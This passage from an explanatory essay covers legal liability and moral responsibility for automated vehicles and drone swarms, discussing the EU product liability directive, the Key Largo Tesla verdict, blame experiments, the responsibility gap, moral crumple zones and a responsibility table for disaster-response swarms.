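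Under the directive, a manufacturer can't reduce what it owes a victim because someone else contributed to the harm. If a court found a defect in a similar crash in Europe, the manufacturer would owe the bystanders all of their compensation. It would then have to recover the driver's share from him under national law. In the camera example, preventing the crash could save the manufacturer the full $129 per car instead of $43, so a $100 camera would be worth installing.

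That comparison assumes equal awards, but European courts usually award much less than $129 million for such losses, and the directive doesn't provide for punitive damages. The directive also lets courts reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, so drivers hurt while ignoring the road may still get little.

When several companies are liable for the same damage, a victim can claim full compensation from any of them, including the maker of a defective component. If a carmaker moved its camera and motor businesses into separate subsidiaries, that might change how the companies split the compensation, but not how much the victim could claim.

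The directive also partly addresses the problem of missing records. If a victim has a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer doesn't comply. The order covers only evidence the manufacturer has, so a company that never recorded the data may avoid this presumption. But if the case is too technically complex for the victim to prove, the court can still presume a defect that it considers likely.

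Records were also an issue in the Key Largo trial, where the victims' lawyers presented evidence about how Tesla had handled the crash data. Tesla maintains that this prejudiced the jury, since the judge had already rejected the claim that the company withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith.

### Whom the public blames

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people to divide the blame for imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver and a secondary driver who could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the primary driver was driving safely until the secondary driver intervened wrongly. In others, the primary driver made a mistake and the secondary driver failed to correct it.

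When only one driver, human or machine, made a mistake, people blamed that driver more. When both the human and the machine made mistakes, people blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues conclude that juries may not put enough pressure on manufacturers to fix their systems, and that national safety rules may be needed instead.

The Key Largo verdict only partly fits this prediction. The jury put two thirds of the fault on the driver, McGee, but it also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million as punishment. McGee's behaviour was bad enough to explain his share of the fault without any bias in favour of machines.

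Later experiments help to explain the result. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) compared mistakes by automated vehicles with mistakes by human drivers in two studies. People blamed the automated vehicles more, even in situations that were harder for machines. It therefore seems more likely that people blame a machine less when there is also a careless human to blame than that they are generally lenient towards machines.

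Beckers and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, tested whether people make allowances for how automation affects drivers. Participants recognised that the driver had become less able to prevent the crash but still blamed the driver most. This is a more serious problem for shared control than the effect Awad and colleagues found, because explaining a driver's limitations may not be enough to excuse the driver.

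All three papers used short descriptions of crashes. Jurors hear from witnesses and lawyers and have to agree with each other, so these experiments can't predict what percentages jurors would choose.

### When nobody seems responsible

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines can leave nobody responsible for the harm they cause. In his view, people are responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A machine that keeps learning may behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could have predicted. Since neither has enough control, it would be unjust to blame either, and the machine itself can't be blamed.

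Walker-Munro and Assaad (2022), in *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind*, describe a similar problem that could arise in a military team. A pilot attacks a convoy because sensor drones have classified its vehicles as legitimate targets, but the convoy is carrying refugees. The pilot decided to attack, but relied on the drones' mistaken classification. Walker-Munro and Assaad argue that when humans and machines constantly exchange information, it becomes hard to tell which of them made a particular decision.

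Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), Nyholm argues that today's automated cars act under human supervision and in pursuit of human goals, so the people who supervise, update or direct them can answer for what the cars do. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Tigard argues that people hold each other responsible in many different ways, and that these practices are flexible enough to cope with new technology.

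A simpler reply is that whoever decided to use a machine whose behaviour nobody could predict can answer for that decision. This works well for a company that sells such a machine, but less well for a pilot under orders to rely on one. Matthias's argument also covers fewer cases than people sometimes suppose. In the Key Largo crash, the alleged defects were choices Tesla's engineers had made about roads, monitoring and braking, not results of unpredictable learning.

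Strict liability can ensure that victims get compensation even when nobody deserves blame, but it doesn't provide everything people want from responsibility. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) reviews an account by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci that divides the responsibility gap into four. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain the decision, no public body that explains it to citizens, or nobody who is aware, able and motivated enough to prevent the harm. Compensation from a manufacturer doesn't directly fill any of these gaps, although the threat of having to pay it may motivate the manufacturer to prevent harm.

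### When the nearest person takes the blame

Matthias worries that nobody will be responsible. With the moral crumple zone, Elish raises almost the opposite worry, that responsibility will fall on the nearest human. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane while trying to work out what was happening. Elish argues that accounts that focus on the pilots' errors pay too little attention to how automation had weakened their flying skills and then suddenly handed them control. After the Uber crash in Tempe, blame also fell on the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors had decided not to charge the company.

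But operators can deserve much of the blame they get. Unlike a driver in the double bind, McGee could easily have prevented the crash by looking at the road. The concept is therefore more useful for guiding an investigation than for deciding its outcome. Investigators should ask what the operator could do and what the designers had led the operator to expect. If they automatically excused anyone supervising a machine, drivers would also have less reason to pay attention.

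The Key Largo verdict shows that a court can hold the company responsible as well as the human. But the verdict took a long lawsuit, and the company had the money to pay. Internal investigators at an airline or a fire service may have less reason to consider whether anyone besides the operator was responsible.

### Matching duties to ability in a drone swarm

Longo proposes that organisations using drone swarms for disaster response avoid moral crumple zones in their teams by drawing up a table that links what the swarm does to the people who influence it. Each person's responsibility should match their actual ability and authority. Longo takes this principle from Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), and it resembles Flemisch's ordering of responsibility, authority and ability.

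| Role | Duty | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Interface engineers | Show clearly how uncertain the information is | Design reviews and tests |
| Operator | Monitor the swarm and decide when to intervene | Mission logs and reviews |
| Mission commander | Set the objectives and acceptable risks | Authorisations and debriefs |
| Organisation | Provide training, procedures and oversight | Audits |

This spreads responsibility beyond the operator, but the table doesn't by itself show whether anyone can carry out their duties. Suppose an operator supervises 30 drones that assess casualties, and needs 10 seconds to check each drone's report. If the drones update their reports every minute, the operator can check only 6 of the 30 reports before the next update. The organisation could use fewer drones, slow down the updates or add operators. Otherwise, whoever approved the system should be responsible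 for the unchecked reports.

Some information would be inadequate even if the operator had time to check it. Longo cites a study in which drones failed to estimate people's heart rates in a third of recordings. An operator can't recover a missing reading by paying more attention, but can send a medic if the screen clearly shows that the reading is missing.

Duties may also need to change during a mission. Researchers are developing swarms that take over tasks when signals such as brain activity suggest that the operator is overloaded. If the swarm takes over assessing casualties, the operator no longer has authority over those assessments and shouldn't be responsible for them. Longo recommends telling operators their current role and letting them challenge changes to it. The logs should also record the reasons available to operators at the time, so that investigators don't judge them by what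 became clear later.

Longo bases the proposal on a review of existing research and describes its recommendations as working hypotheses. Such a table would also be easy to misuse. If an organisation wrote "decide when to intervene" in the operator's row without checking whether the operator had time to do so, investigators could use the table as evidence against the operator, whom it was meant to protect.
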